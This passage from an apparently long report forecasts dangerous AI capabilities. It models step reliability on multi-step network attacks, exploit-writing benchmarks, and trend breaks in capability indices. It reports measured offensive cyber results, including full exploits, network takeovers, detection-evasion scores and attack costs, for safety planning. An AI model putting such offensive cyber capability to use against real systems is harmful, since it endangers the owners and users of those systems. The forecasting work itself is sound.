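Each B is a model's score on a cheap benchmark, and past trials determine the weights, β. For a new model, the forecaster would predict uplift from its benchmark scores and run a human trial only as a spot check or if the prediction exceeded a preset level.

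There are too few past trials to fit this equation well. In Vaccaro and colleagues' review, one Anthropic trial on reconstructing a virus gave ratios of 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. The ratios rise with newer models, but three points can't determine the weights of several benchmarks that tend to rise together. The ratios are also noisy. For planning how to acquire a biological weapon, Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 2.1 in the trial in its system card and 1.5 in a later trial. That gap is larger than the one between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 in the virus trial.

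The choice of past trials matters even more. Weights fitted to written tasks, where Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold gain, would greatly overestimate the help that Hong and colleagues measured in the laboratory. Saturation would lead to underestimates, because the predicted uplift stops rising when the benchmark scores reach their ceilings, even if newer models help people more. Ability scores from item response theory would delay this if some of the underlying tests were not yet saturated. A developer using the equation should therefore schedule a new human trial once most of the benchmarks pass about 90%, whatever uplift the equation predicts.

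## Whether dangerous skills appear gradually or suddenly

A test that is too hard gives as little information as a saturated one. No model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges before April 2025, yet a year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. A forecaster who had only those scores in early 2025 would have had no trend to extrapolate, because every score was zero.

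When people say that a dangerous skill appeared suddenly, they may mean a jump in the measured score, in the model's underlying skill, or in the harm someone could do with the model. Each can happen without the others. A strict scoring rule can turn steady improvement into a sudden rise in the score, while an average over many tasks can hide the sudden arrival of one skill. The potential for harm can grow just because a model becomes cheaper to run.

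### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which are missing from small language models and appear abruptly in larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models do no better than random guessing on such a task until they reach a certain scale, after which they do much better. Examples include multi-step reasoning and some specialized coding tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) says many readers took this as evidence that nobody could forecast such abilities.

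Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric creates many of the jumps. An exact-match metric gives a ten-digit answer with one wrong digit the same score as no answer. Smoother metrics, such as the probability the model assigns to each correct token, improved steadily with scale on the same tasks. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the BIG-Bench team, which built a large collection of tests, had already noticed that the abrupt leaps in their results disappeared when they gave partial credit.

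An all-or-nothing score can jump while the skill behind it grows steadily. The jump can still matter for safety, because an exploit that almost works may be useless to an attacker. The all-or-nothing score can therefore be the better measure of danger, even when a smooth score is easier to forecast.

### Jumps that smooth metrics do not remove

Du and colleagues later plotted performance against pre-training loss instead of model size and found that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a certain level. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point".

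Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes they fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As model size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful models rose gradually.

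The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer. They also appeared when Zhao and colleagues partly reset a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 80 times and retrained it each time on a mix of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, some copies scored near 0% and others scored 25% or more, the level of random guessing. However, the low-scoring copies had failed to learn the answer format, so this gap is weak evidence of a difference in knowledge or reasoning.

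*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters as they trained. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. The timing varied with the random seed, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. The jump coincided with the model learning which earlier tokens to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into the checkpoint just before the jump recovered most of the improvement.

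These experiments are good evidence that individual skills can appear suddenly in small models. But those skills are far simpler than writing an exploit, and a dangerous skill may combine hundreds of them, each learned at a different time. A pass rate averaged over many tasks could then rise smoothly even if the model learned every task abruptly.

The main lesson for forecasters is that chance affects when a skill first appears. Suppose the probability that a training run produces some skill is 10% in one generation, 30% in the next and 60% in the one after. A developer that trains one model per generation has a 63% chance of seeing no sign of the skill in the first two, even though its probability has tripled. If five developers each train a model independently, the chance that at least one of their first-generation models has the skill is 41%. A frontier series can therefore jump early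 because one developer's training run happened to produce the skill.

### Reliability over a chain of 32 steps

Many attacks succeed only if every step succeeds. If a model completes each of 32 steps with the same probability r, independently of the others, it completes the full attack with probability r³². If a run ends at the first failed step, the average number of completed steps is r + r² + … + r³².

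| Reliability per step | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

Raising reliability from 90% to 99% per step turns full completion from a rarity into the usual result. The skill behind this can improve gradually. The change is 2.4 logits, which takes 19 months at the 1.5 logits a year used in earlier examples. A tester who counted only full completions could easily miss the early part of the rise, because a model with 90% reliability per step has a 71% chance of failing all ten runs.

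By the same arithmetic, a real change in skill could greatly raise the completion rate. Suppose a model with 90% reliability on each of the 32 steps learns to notice when a step has failed and retry it once, with the same chance of success. Because this habit applies to every step, reliability per step rises to 99%, and full completions rise from 3% to 72%.

### "The Last Ones" by steps and by full completions

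AISI's study of its networks measured how many steps models completed on "The Last Ones", a company network with a 32-step attack. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). No model finished the attack during those 18 months, so counting only full completions would have shown no progress.

The next table uses runs with up to 100 million tokens, from AISI's tests and from the joint assessment that NIST published. The last column shows how often each model should finish, given the reliability per step that would produce its average.

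| Model | Average steps | Full completions | Prediction from independent, equally hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 25% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 80% |

The predictions are much closer than the apprentice-task estimate of one success in 180 attempts, but they are all too high. The first three models finished four runs out of 30, and the prediction was about nine. With so few runs, some of the difference could be chance.

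The steps probably aren't independent either, because some are much harder than others. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Running out of tokens could also stop a model late in the attack.

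Improvement on a single hard step can make the rate of full completions jump. If a model completes each of 31 steps with 99% reliability and one harder step with 20%, it finishes 15% of runs. Raising the hard step to 90% increases that to 66%, with no change on the other 31. A forecaster who knows where models stall can test that step separately.

The rise looks less abrupt when measured in steps, but it still isn't steady. GPT-4o's performance levelled off before 10 million tokens, so its average would probably have stayed near 1.7 with a larger budget. On that assumption, the average with 100 million tokens rose by about 14 steps in the 18 months to Opus 4.6, then by six in about two months with Mythos Preview, almost four times the earlier monthly pace. The later steps may have been easier, but the scoring rule alone doesn't explain the faster rise.

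### Measures that rise before the first full success

Partial credit requires someone to list the steps and decide how much each is worth. Counting the steps equally can exaggerate progress. The best run in AISI's study completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps would have taken an expert only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours needed for all 32 (43%). Step lists also work best on networks with a planted attack path, and Zero Energy doesn't have one.

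**Milestones** group steps into larger stages. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes nine milestones in "The Last Ones". Testers can also start the model at each milestone in turn, then multiply the success rates to estimate how often it would complete the whole attack. If a model succeeded half the time on each of nine stages, the estimate would be 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%. Ten runs per stage would take 90 short runs, while a single success from start to finish would take about 500 long ones on average. The method assumes that a model does as well from a prepared starting point as from one it reached itself. The estimate can also miss routes that skip a milestone.

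Repeated attempts require no such assumptions about the path, but they are expensive. A model that succeeds 1% of the time needs 299 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs about $85 for Opus 4.6, so the test would cost about $25,000, compared with $850 for ten runs. One success in 299 attempts shows that the model can complete the attack, but not that an attacker could afford the failed attempts or avoid detection during them.

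When a model fails a task, the amount of expert help it needs to finish shows how close it was to succeeding. In Google DeepMind's 2024 dangerous capability evaluations, experts could choose the best of several model outputs, which let the test continue past points where the model would otherwise have failed. Choosing one of eight outputs supplies three bits of information (log₂ 8). If successive models need fewer bits to finish the same task, they are getting closer to doing it alone.

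Expert help takes hours of skilled work, and its effectiveness may vary between experts. Estimating the model's unaided success rate from it also requires an assumption about how many outputs would have worked at each choice. If an expert chooses among eight outputs four times, and only one would have worked each time, the unaided rate is (1/8)⁴, or about one in 4,100. The rate is higher if several of the eight would have worked.

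These measures are most useful when testers record them for every model from the start. A forecaster can then check whether the models that completed more steps, or needed less help, were the ones whose later versions fully succeeded.

### The rise in full exploits in 2026

Exploit development is the strongest recent case for a sudden change. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic found that earlier models could rarely write exploits that achieve this, while Mythos Preview often did, even with minimal information about the flaw.

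ExploitBench shows how much the scoring rule matters. It gives credit for each of 16 capabilities in a sequence that ends with arbitrary code execution. NIST reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% in July 2026 but achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. Counting only full exploits would suggest that Kimi K3 had no relevant skill.

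The ladder also shows how steady progress could produce the rise. If its 16 rungs were independent and equally hard, Kimi K3's score of 32% would mean about 85% reliability per rung. Raising that to just under 96% would give full exploits on 20 of the 41 flaws. This improvement of 1.4 logits would take 11 months at 1.5 logits a year. But the same calculation predicts about three full exploits for Kimi K3, which had none. The top rungs may therefore be harder than the lower ones, and a model that learned to pass them could improve abruptly.

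Epoch AI's combined cyber index supports the view that progress was more gradual. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's straight-line trend since early 2025, so the trend would have reached the same level before the end of 2026. The index uses partial credit on ExploitBench, but it also includes ExploitGym, which counts only full exploits. Progress was also uneven across skills. Epoch AI found much weaker evidence of a leap in finding flaws, partly because earlier models were already good at it. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and reported four false positives.

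Test results for the next large advance were also mixed. Constantin reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges on FrontierCyber, a set of attacks on real software and hardware, and Astra solved 86. On tests of evading detection, Sol scored 51% and Astra 52%.

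The jump from never to always on Zero Energy therefore exaggerates the general improvement, which was still large. There is also some evidence that the models work differently. According to Constantin, AISI said the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior it hadn't seen on its earlier networks. Such behavior could improve performance on many steps at once, as in the retry example.

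The results show a sudden rise in full exploits and successful attacks, and faster but less abrupt growth in the skills behind them. They can't show whether any one skill appeared suddenly during training, because outside testers see a new model only every few months. Developers could find out by running the same tests on checkpoints saved during training.

### From a jump in skill to a jump in harm

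Data on harm doesn't closely follow the test scores. Epoch AI counted serious flaws recorded by 21 organizations after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. It covers flaws found rather than attacks, and defenders had up to $100 million in model credits to look for them, so the increase could come largely from greater spending.

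*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of discovered flaws. Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the National Cyber Security Centre had found a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new capability. It attributed the change to attackers working faster, more persistently and on a larger scale at lower cost, helped by attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access.

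That is evidence of a rise in harm without a matching jump in what attackers can do. Attacks can also become profitable once their cost falls below a threshold. The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, though both solved the network in every completed run. An attacker who expected to earn $300 from each such attack would lose money with the older model and make money with the newer one, with no change in the success rate.

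The comparison is only illustrative. The runs had no cyber safeguards and no security team defending the network, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. But the comparison shows why forecasting harm requires data on prices, access and defenses as well as test scores.

### When every model scores zero

A series of zero scores still limits how capable the models can be. If a model fails all 40 independent tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 7%. If the skill then grows by 1.5 logits a year, it would take at least 20 months for a model to reach 50%.

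That estimate is sensitive to both assumptions. If the 40 tasks belong to six families and a model tends to pass or fail a whole family, the results are closer to six independent failures than to 40. The upper bound then rises to 39%, and the estimated wait for a 50% score falls to three and a half months. The growth rate also has to come from other tests, because scores of zero can't be used to estimate it.

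If every model has scored zero on a test, the scores can't be used to estimate the latest date by which models will reach the threshold. A logistic curve fits these scores better the later its inflection point, and a constant success rate of zero fits best. A forecaster who predicts that models will reach the threshold "in 2030 or later" because every score is zero is treating a lack of information as evidence for a late date.

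Easier tests of related skills can help predict when models will pass harder ones, if they really are easier for models. FrontierCyber sorts its challenges into four levels by predicted difficulty. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any at the top level, Elite. Sol solved 14% of Easy, 15% of Medium and 17% of Hard challenges, so the labels didn't match what was difficult for that model. The gap between Hard and Elite could therefore be small or very large, which makes it hard to estimate from progress at the lower levels when models will solve an Elite challenge.

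Researchers are also looking inside models for signs that a skill will appear. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when small models would acquire certain skills by watching for an internal mechanism that forms first. An early checkpoint of OLMo-2, an open model, had the mechanism but not yet the skill. Howe also trained 33 models that could not acquire the skill to measure how often the method raised false alarms.

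The method requires a known internal precursor to the skill, and nobody has identified one for taking over a company network. It also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of closed models often lack. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes another approach. Researchers fine-tune smaller models on a task so that the skill appears earlier, then use the shift to estimate when it will appear without the extra training. Using this approach for dangerous skills means deliberately making a model more dangerous, so it requires strict security.

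When models score zero on a test, a useful forecast would give an upper bound on their current success rate, the earliest date they could cross the threshold under a stated growth rate, and the probability that the next generation will succeed for the first time. That probability should be based on partial credit and related tests. It should rise with each generation if models are completing more steps or needing less expert help, even while the main score stays at zero.

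## Telling a trend break from an unusual model

When a new model scores far above the trend, forecasters have to decide whether the trend has changed. In May 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both far exceeded its cyber trend, AISI said it couldn't yet tell whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

### Four patterns that begin alike

Suppose an index has been rising by one point a month, and a new model scores six points above the trend line. The table shows how far above the old line later models would score under four explanations for the gap.

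| Explanation | At release | 3 months later | 6 months later | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outlier | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jump in level | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Slope doubled six months before release | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Steady acceleration that began a year before release | 6 | 9 | 14 | 24 |

On release day, the explanations are indistinguishable. After three months, the scores expected under the jump and the doubled slope differ by three points, about the margin of error of a single score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

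The frontier rule makes outliers harder to recognize. If later models fall back to the old trend line, they don't beat the outlier's record, so they never enter the frontier series. After a surprisingly high score, a forecaster should track every developer's best new model, whether or not it sets a record.

GPT-4 was an outlier of this kind. It scored 126.2 on the ECI in March 2023, about three points above the trend that Epoch AI later fitted to models of its type. No model beat it until Claude 3 Opus, almost a year later. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls that time at the top a record.

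The first reasoning models began a lasting change in the trend, but this wasn't obvious from their first score. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, which was four points above the old trend line but still within the 90% prediction interval for the next record, whose upper limit was 137.7. It was o1's score of 142.7 in December that first fell clearly outside the interval. Epoch AI calculated these intervals in 2026 using later data, so a forecaster at the time would have been even less certain.

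### From points to months

A lead in points is hard to interpret, but dividing it by the slope of the trend converts it into time:

months ahead = 12 × (score − trend value)/(points gained per year)

When o1 came out, the old trend line stood at 134.3 and was rising by 6.4 points a year. o1 scored 8.4 points above the line, which put it about 16 months ahead of the old trend. Using the faster slope of later reasoning models, 14.2 points a year, would give a lead of only seven months. The older slope is the right one because the aim is to find when the old trend would have reached o1's score.

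### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine learning problems

Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways, in case the choice of models affected the result. One version kept only models that set a record on release. Another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The other two turned the records into daily values, either by carrying the latest record forward or by drawing a straight line from one record to the next. The straight lines prevent more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

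The researchers then fitted eight curves to each version, with t as the number of years since the first score:

| Curve | Formula or rule |
|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a line that bends at a single date |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
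| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch AI allowed the last five curves to bend upward but not downward. The study could therefore distinguish steady progress from acceleration, but was poorly suited to detecting a slowdown.

The researchers fitted each curve to the early data and measured its errors on all later data. They then added one more observation and repeated this. They had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. They also checked whether dropping any one model, or any block of days covering a tenth of the data, would change which curve ranked first. A curve that beat the overall top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these checks counted as one of the best.

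Three of the four measures showed a speed-up, and WeirdML did not. The reasoning split did best on those three, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and a slope two to three times as steep as before. Several of the upward-bending curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the study is much better evidence that progress sped up than of how. The data for the earliest ECI fits ended in June 2024, before any reasoning model existed, so only the later fits could test the split.

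WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working under such limits. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break in the trend.

### Fourteen points a year against six

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the ECI result and found that the frontier had gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The two trend lines are based on 13 and 10 record-setting models, respectively.

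The slower slope depends heavily on GPT-4. Refitting the line to Epoch AI's published scores without GPT-4 raises the slope from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year, so reasoning models would improve about 1.3 times as fast as their predecessors instead of more than twice as fast. GPT-4 has so much influence because it is almost a year older than the next model in the series and scored unusually well for its date.

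Leaving GPT-4 out causes a different problem, because the remaining line covers a single year and begins with Claude 3 Opus, which was below the original trend. The slope of 10.8 is therefore probably too high. The other results depend less on which models are included. The slope for reasoning models is still 13.9 without o1-mini, and the jump in September 2024 is about five points with or without GPT-4. Epoch AI's data thus support a jump in level more firmly than a doubling of the slope.

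### Choosing the break date after the fact

A single straight line fits the ECI frontier well from o3 in April 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. GPT-5 Pro, in October 2025, was two points below that line. Splitting the series at this low point makes the growth before it look slow, at 7 points a year, and the growth after it look fast, at 18 points a year. A forecaster who did this could announce that progress had more than doubled in speed.

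Searching for a break date also makes false alarms more likely. If nothing has changed, a test at one date chosen in advance gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Ten independent tests would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Tests at neighboring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower than 40% but still well above 5%.

One remedy is to charge the curve for its extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion, which Epoch AI used to choose between a straight and a bent line, does this:

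BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of scores, k is the number of parameters and RSS is the sum of squared errors. The curve with the lower BIC is preferred. A bend adds two parameters, the new slope and the date of the change. To get a lower BIC than the straight line, the bent line has to reduce RSS by at least 26% with 20 scores, or 37% with 10. Two unconnected lines add three parameters, so with 20 scores they have to reduce RSS by at least 36%.

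The forecaster can also take the break date from an event outside the data, such as the release of o1, and then test the break on models released afterwards. Epoch AI did something similar when it split models by type, although its researchers already knew that reasoning models had done well when they chose that split.

A change in the tests can also look like a break. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) warns that its trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. A real improvement should usually appear at more than one success level. Readers of *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, noticed that Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was far above the trend, but its 80% horizon was on a straight line through earlier models. That made a measurement error in the 50% figure more likely.

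### The surprise of April 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025 on Cyber-ECI, its index of cyber benchmarks, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, released about two weeks later, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, and the trend is based on little more than a year of data.

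Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and Anthropic's test on cryptocurrency programs. Two of these were new benchmarks, so a change in the mix of tests might have exaggerated the jump. That change can't explain the whole jump, because both models also beat the trend on AISI's existing task suite.

General ability did not jump in the same way. Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, scored 162.5 on the ECI in June, only half a point above the trend. Even if Mythos Preview had been as capable in April as Fable 5 was in June, it would have been about two and a half months ahead on the general index, compared with seven on the cyber index. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that cyber skills are increasingly a by-product of broader gains in programming and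 autonomy. The ECI scores suggest that this explains at most part of Mythos Preview's lead on the cyber index.

### What later models showed

If Mythos Preview had been an outlier seven months ahead of the old trend, models on that trend would not have matched it until November. Later models beat it before then on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% in June, and GPT-6 Astra completed 59% in September.

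That is a gain of about 1.25 logits in five months. Astra also did far better than its predecessor on other hard cyber tests, which is convincing evidence of improvement, but the exact rate is uncertain because Astra's result covers only ten challenges.

Saturated tests give a misleading picture of progress over the same months. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai measured its GLM-5.3 at 84.5% on CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI had already judged that Mythos Preview essentially saturated the test, so these nearly equal scores are weak evidence of a plateau in capability.

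GLM-5.3 is also evidence that the advance did not depend on something only Anthropic could do. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say in an Anthropic post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that the model can build complete exploits on its own, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It may still be somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview, because Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it level with the best closed models from 6–7 months earlier, before Mythos Preview.

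For cyber skills, a lone outlier and a return to the old trend both fit the results badly. A one-off jump fits the results up to July quite well. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview, as expected from two months of progress at the old pace, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's Zero Energy network. Astra's results in September look like either a second jump or a steeper slope. The steeper slope is now slightly more likely, because two large advances within six months would be a coincidence if the pace hadn't changed.

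On the general index, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were each about two points below the trend in July, and no model set a record that month or in August. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) then reported scores of 169 for GPT-6 Astra and 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which was released on 9 November. Extending the September trend gives 167.9 for that date, so Fable 5.2 was 6.1 points, or about five months, ahead. Its score is almost exactly at the top of the 90% prediction interval. Epoch AI had changed its method for calculating the index in the meantime, but that moved scores by only about a point on average.

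Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2 is just one data point. But they also give Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so the two are close, and more than one developer was probably above the trend by the autumn.

### Whether a faster pace can last

The score history can't show whether a faster pace will continue. That depends on what caused it, and the main candidates predict different patterns.

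**Reinforcement learning** could produce a temporary period of fast growth in scores. If the compute used for it starts at about a hundredth of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, it would match pre-training compute after eight months. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the total compute budget. *METR Time Horizons* uses a similar argument to predict that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027.

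A slowdown would leave the earlier gains in place. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven, horizons would be about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, a lasting jump equal to roughly two years of progress at the older pace.

There are signs that scaling is getting harder. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says every developer is having some problems scaling up reinforcement learning. Total computing power is also growing more slowly. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The predicted slowdown has another year to appear, but it hadn't by November 2026, when METR's horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months.

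**Run-time computation** raises scores whenever testers or users can afford to let a model work longer. In the Lyptus Research study that The Decoder covered, giving one model five times as many tokens more than tripled its cyber horizon. These gains end when budgets stop growing, although falling prices can postpone that. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than for any other transformative technology in history.

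Larger token budgets can't explain the surprising results on AISI's task suite, because AISI set the same token cap for every model. They may explain more of the results on the simulated networks, where the cap was much higher.

**AI speeding up AI research** would be the strongest reason to expect a break to last. Better models would speed up research, which would produce better models sooner, so the slope would keep rising. METR's October estimate that progress was about twice as fast as before and Fable 5.2's high score both fit this account. Stewart also mentions soaring internal spending on AI coding at OpenAI. That spending is evidence that staff use the tools heavily, but it doesn't measure how much sooner the next model arrives.

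That effect is hard to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many developers now run several AI agents at once, which complicates any measure based on how long a task takes. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that models would need horizons of around six months before they roughly doubled the speed of companies' research. Horizons were only about a working week when METR made its October estimate. Either AI began speeding up research much earlier than that guess implied, or something else caused part of the acceleration.

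Epoch AI found its speed-up in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A computer can also check whether an exploit works, so a faster pace is more likely to last in cyberattack than in laboratory troubleshooting. Forecasters would need evidence from biology tests before assuming that a break in cyberattack scores also applies to biology.

### A rule for updating the forecast

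A forecaster can keep two trends, one with the long-run slope and one with the recent slope, and let each new model change the odds between them. This takes four steps:

1. Write down both trends before the next release, including their starting dates.
2. Assign starting odds. Equal odds are reasonable if the break has a known cause and appears on several kinds of test. Otherwise, odds of 3 to 1 in favor of the long-run slope are safer.
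3. For each developer's best new model, calculate x, the number of months by which it is ahead of the long-run trend. If the recent trend predicts a lead of m months, multiply the odds on the recent trend by exp[(x² − (x − m)²)/(2σ²)], where σ is the typical error in months.
4. Publish the forecast from each trend together with its probability.

On the general index, for example, the long-run trend is 14 points a year, and the alternative is that the slope doubled when Fable 5 came out in June 2026. Epoch AI's prediction interval implies a σ of about three months.

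| Model | Months ahead | Lead if the slope doubled | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | −1.7 | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | −1.8 | 1.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

Together, the four models' scores multiply the odds of a doubled slope by about 3. A forecaster who started at 3 to 1 against it would now consider the two trends equally likely. Almost all of the support comes from Fable 5.2, so someone who chose the doubled slope because it matched that model's score would have to discount the result.

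The long-run trend reaches an ECI of 190 around June 2028, and the doubled slope reaches it around June 2027. Averaging the two slopes would hide this one-year gap, and a single date at the end of 2027 would be wrong under both.

Giving the recent slope too little weight can make a forecast too low. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour software horizon put only about a quarter of the weight on METR's trend since 2023. Extrapolating that trend alone would have given about 40 hours by the end of the year, roughly what GPT-6 Astra reached on METR's newer tasks.

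How many more models a forecaster needs depends on which patterns they want to tell apart. The next table assumes one leading model every two months, a σ of three months and a target of 20-to-1 odds on average. The size of a lasting jump is uncertain, so only growth in the lead can distinguish one from a new slope.

| Comparison after a seven-month surprise | Further models | Time |
|---|---|---|
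| One outlier or a lasting seven-month jump | 2 | 4 months |
| A jump or a doubled slope | 5 | 10 months |
| A jump or a slope 50% steeper | 8 | 16 months |

These are minimums, because models that take the same tests share some of their errors. By this count, a forecaster could have rejected the idea that Mythos Preview was a lone outlier by August 2026, but would need leading models' cyber scores up to at least February 2027 to tell a jump from a doubled slope. A developer whose safeguards take six months to build would have to start before February 2027, using the earlier of the two projected dates.

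## Backtesting the methods on past benchmarks

A backtest measures how wrong a forecasting method would have been in the past. The forecaster picks an old date, hides all later results, makes a forecast and compares it with what happened. If several curves fit the earlier scores equally well, the forecaster can then judge them by how well they predict the later ones.

### How to run one

1. Write down the whole method, including the frontier rule, the curve and its ceiling.
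2. Choose several past cut-off dates before looking at how well the method does on any of them.
3. For each cut-off, rebuild the dataset as it stood on that date and fit the curve to it.
4. Forecast scores at fixed distances, such as 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, with intervals.
5. Compare the forecasts with the outcomes, separately for each distance.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with a simple baseline, such as assuming that the current record will stand.

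Statisticians call this an expanding window, because each later cut-off adds data to the fit. The usual measure of error is the root-mean-square error:

RMSE = √(Σ(forecast − actual)²/n)

An RMSE of 0.08 means that forecasts typically miss by about 8 percentage points. RMSE doesn't show whether the forecasts are too high or too low, so the forecaster should also report the average of forecast minus actual score. A method that is always 8 points too low is more dangerous for safety planning than one that misses equally in both directions, but it is easier to correct.

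Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. It takes many forecasts to measure. If a method's "95%" intervals really contain only 80% of outcomes, it still has a 7% chance of missing at most once in 20 independent forecasts. Coverage also rewards uselessly wide intervals. The interval score corrects for this by adding a penalty for misses to the interval's width:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

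For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each percentage point by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds ten to the score. Lower scores are better. If the outcome is 82%, an interval of 50–75% scores 95, which is 25 for its width plus 70 for missing by seven points. An interval of 30–90% scores 60 for its width alone, so it does better here, but it would do worse than the narrower interval if the outcome were 70%.

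### A small backtest on Cybench

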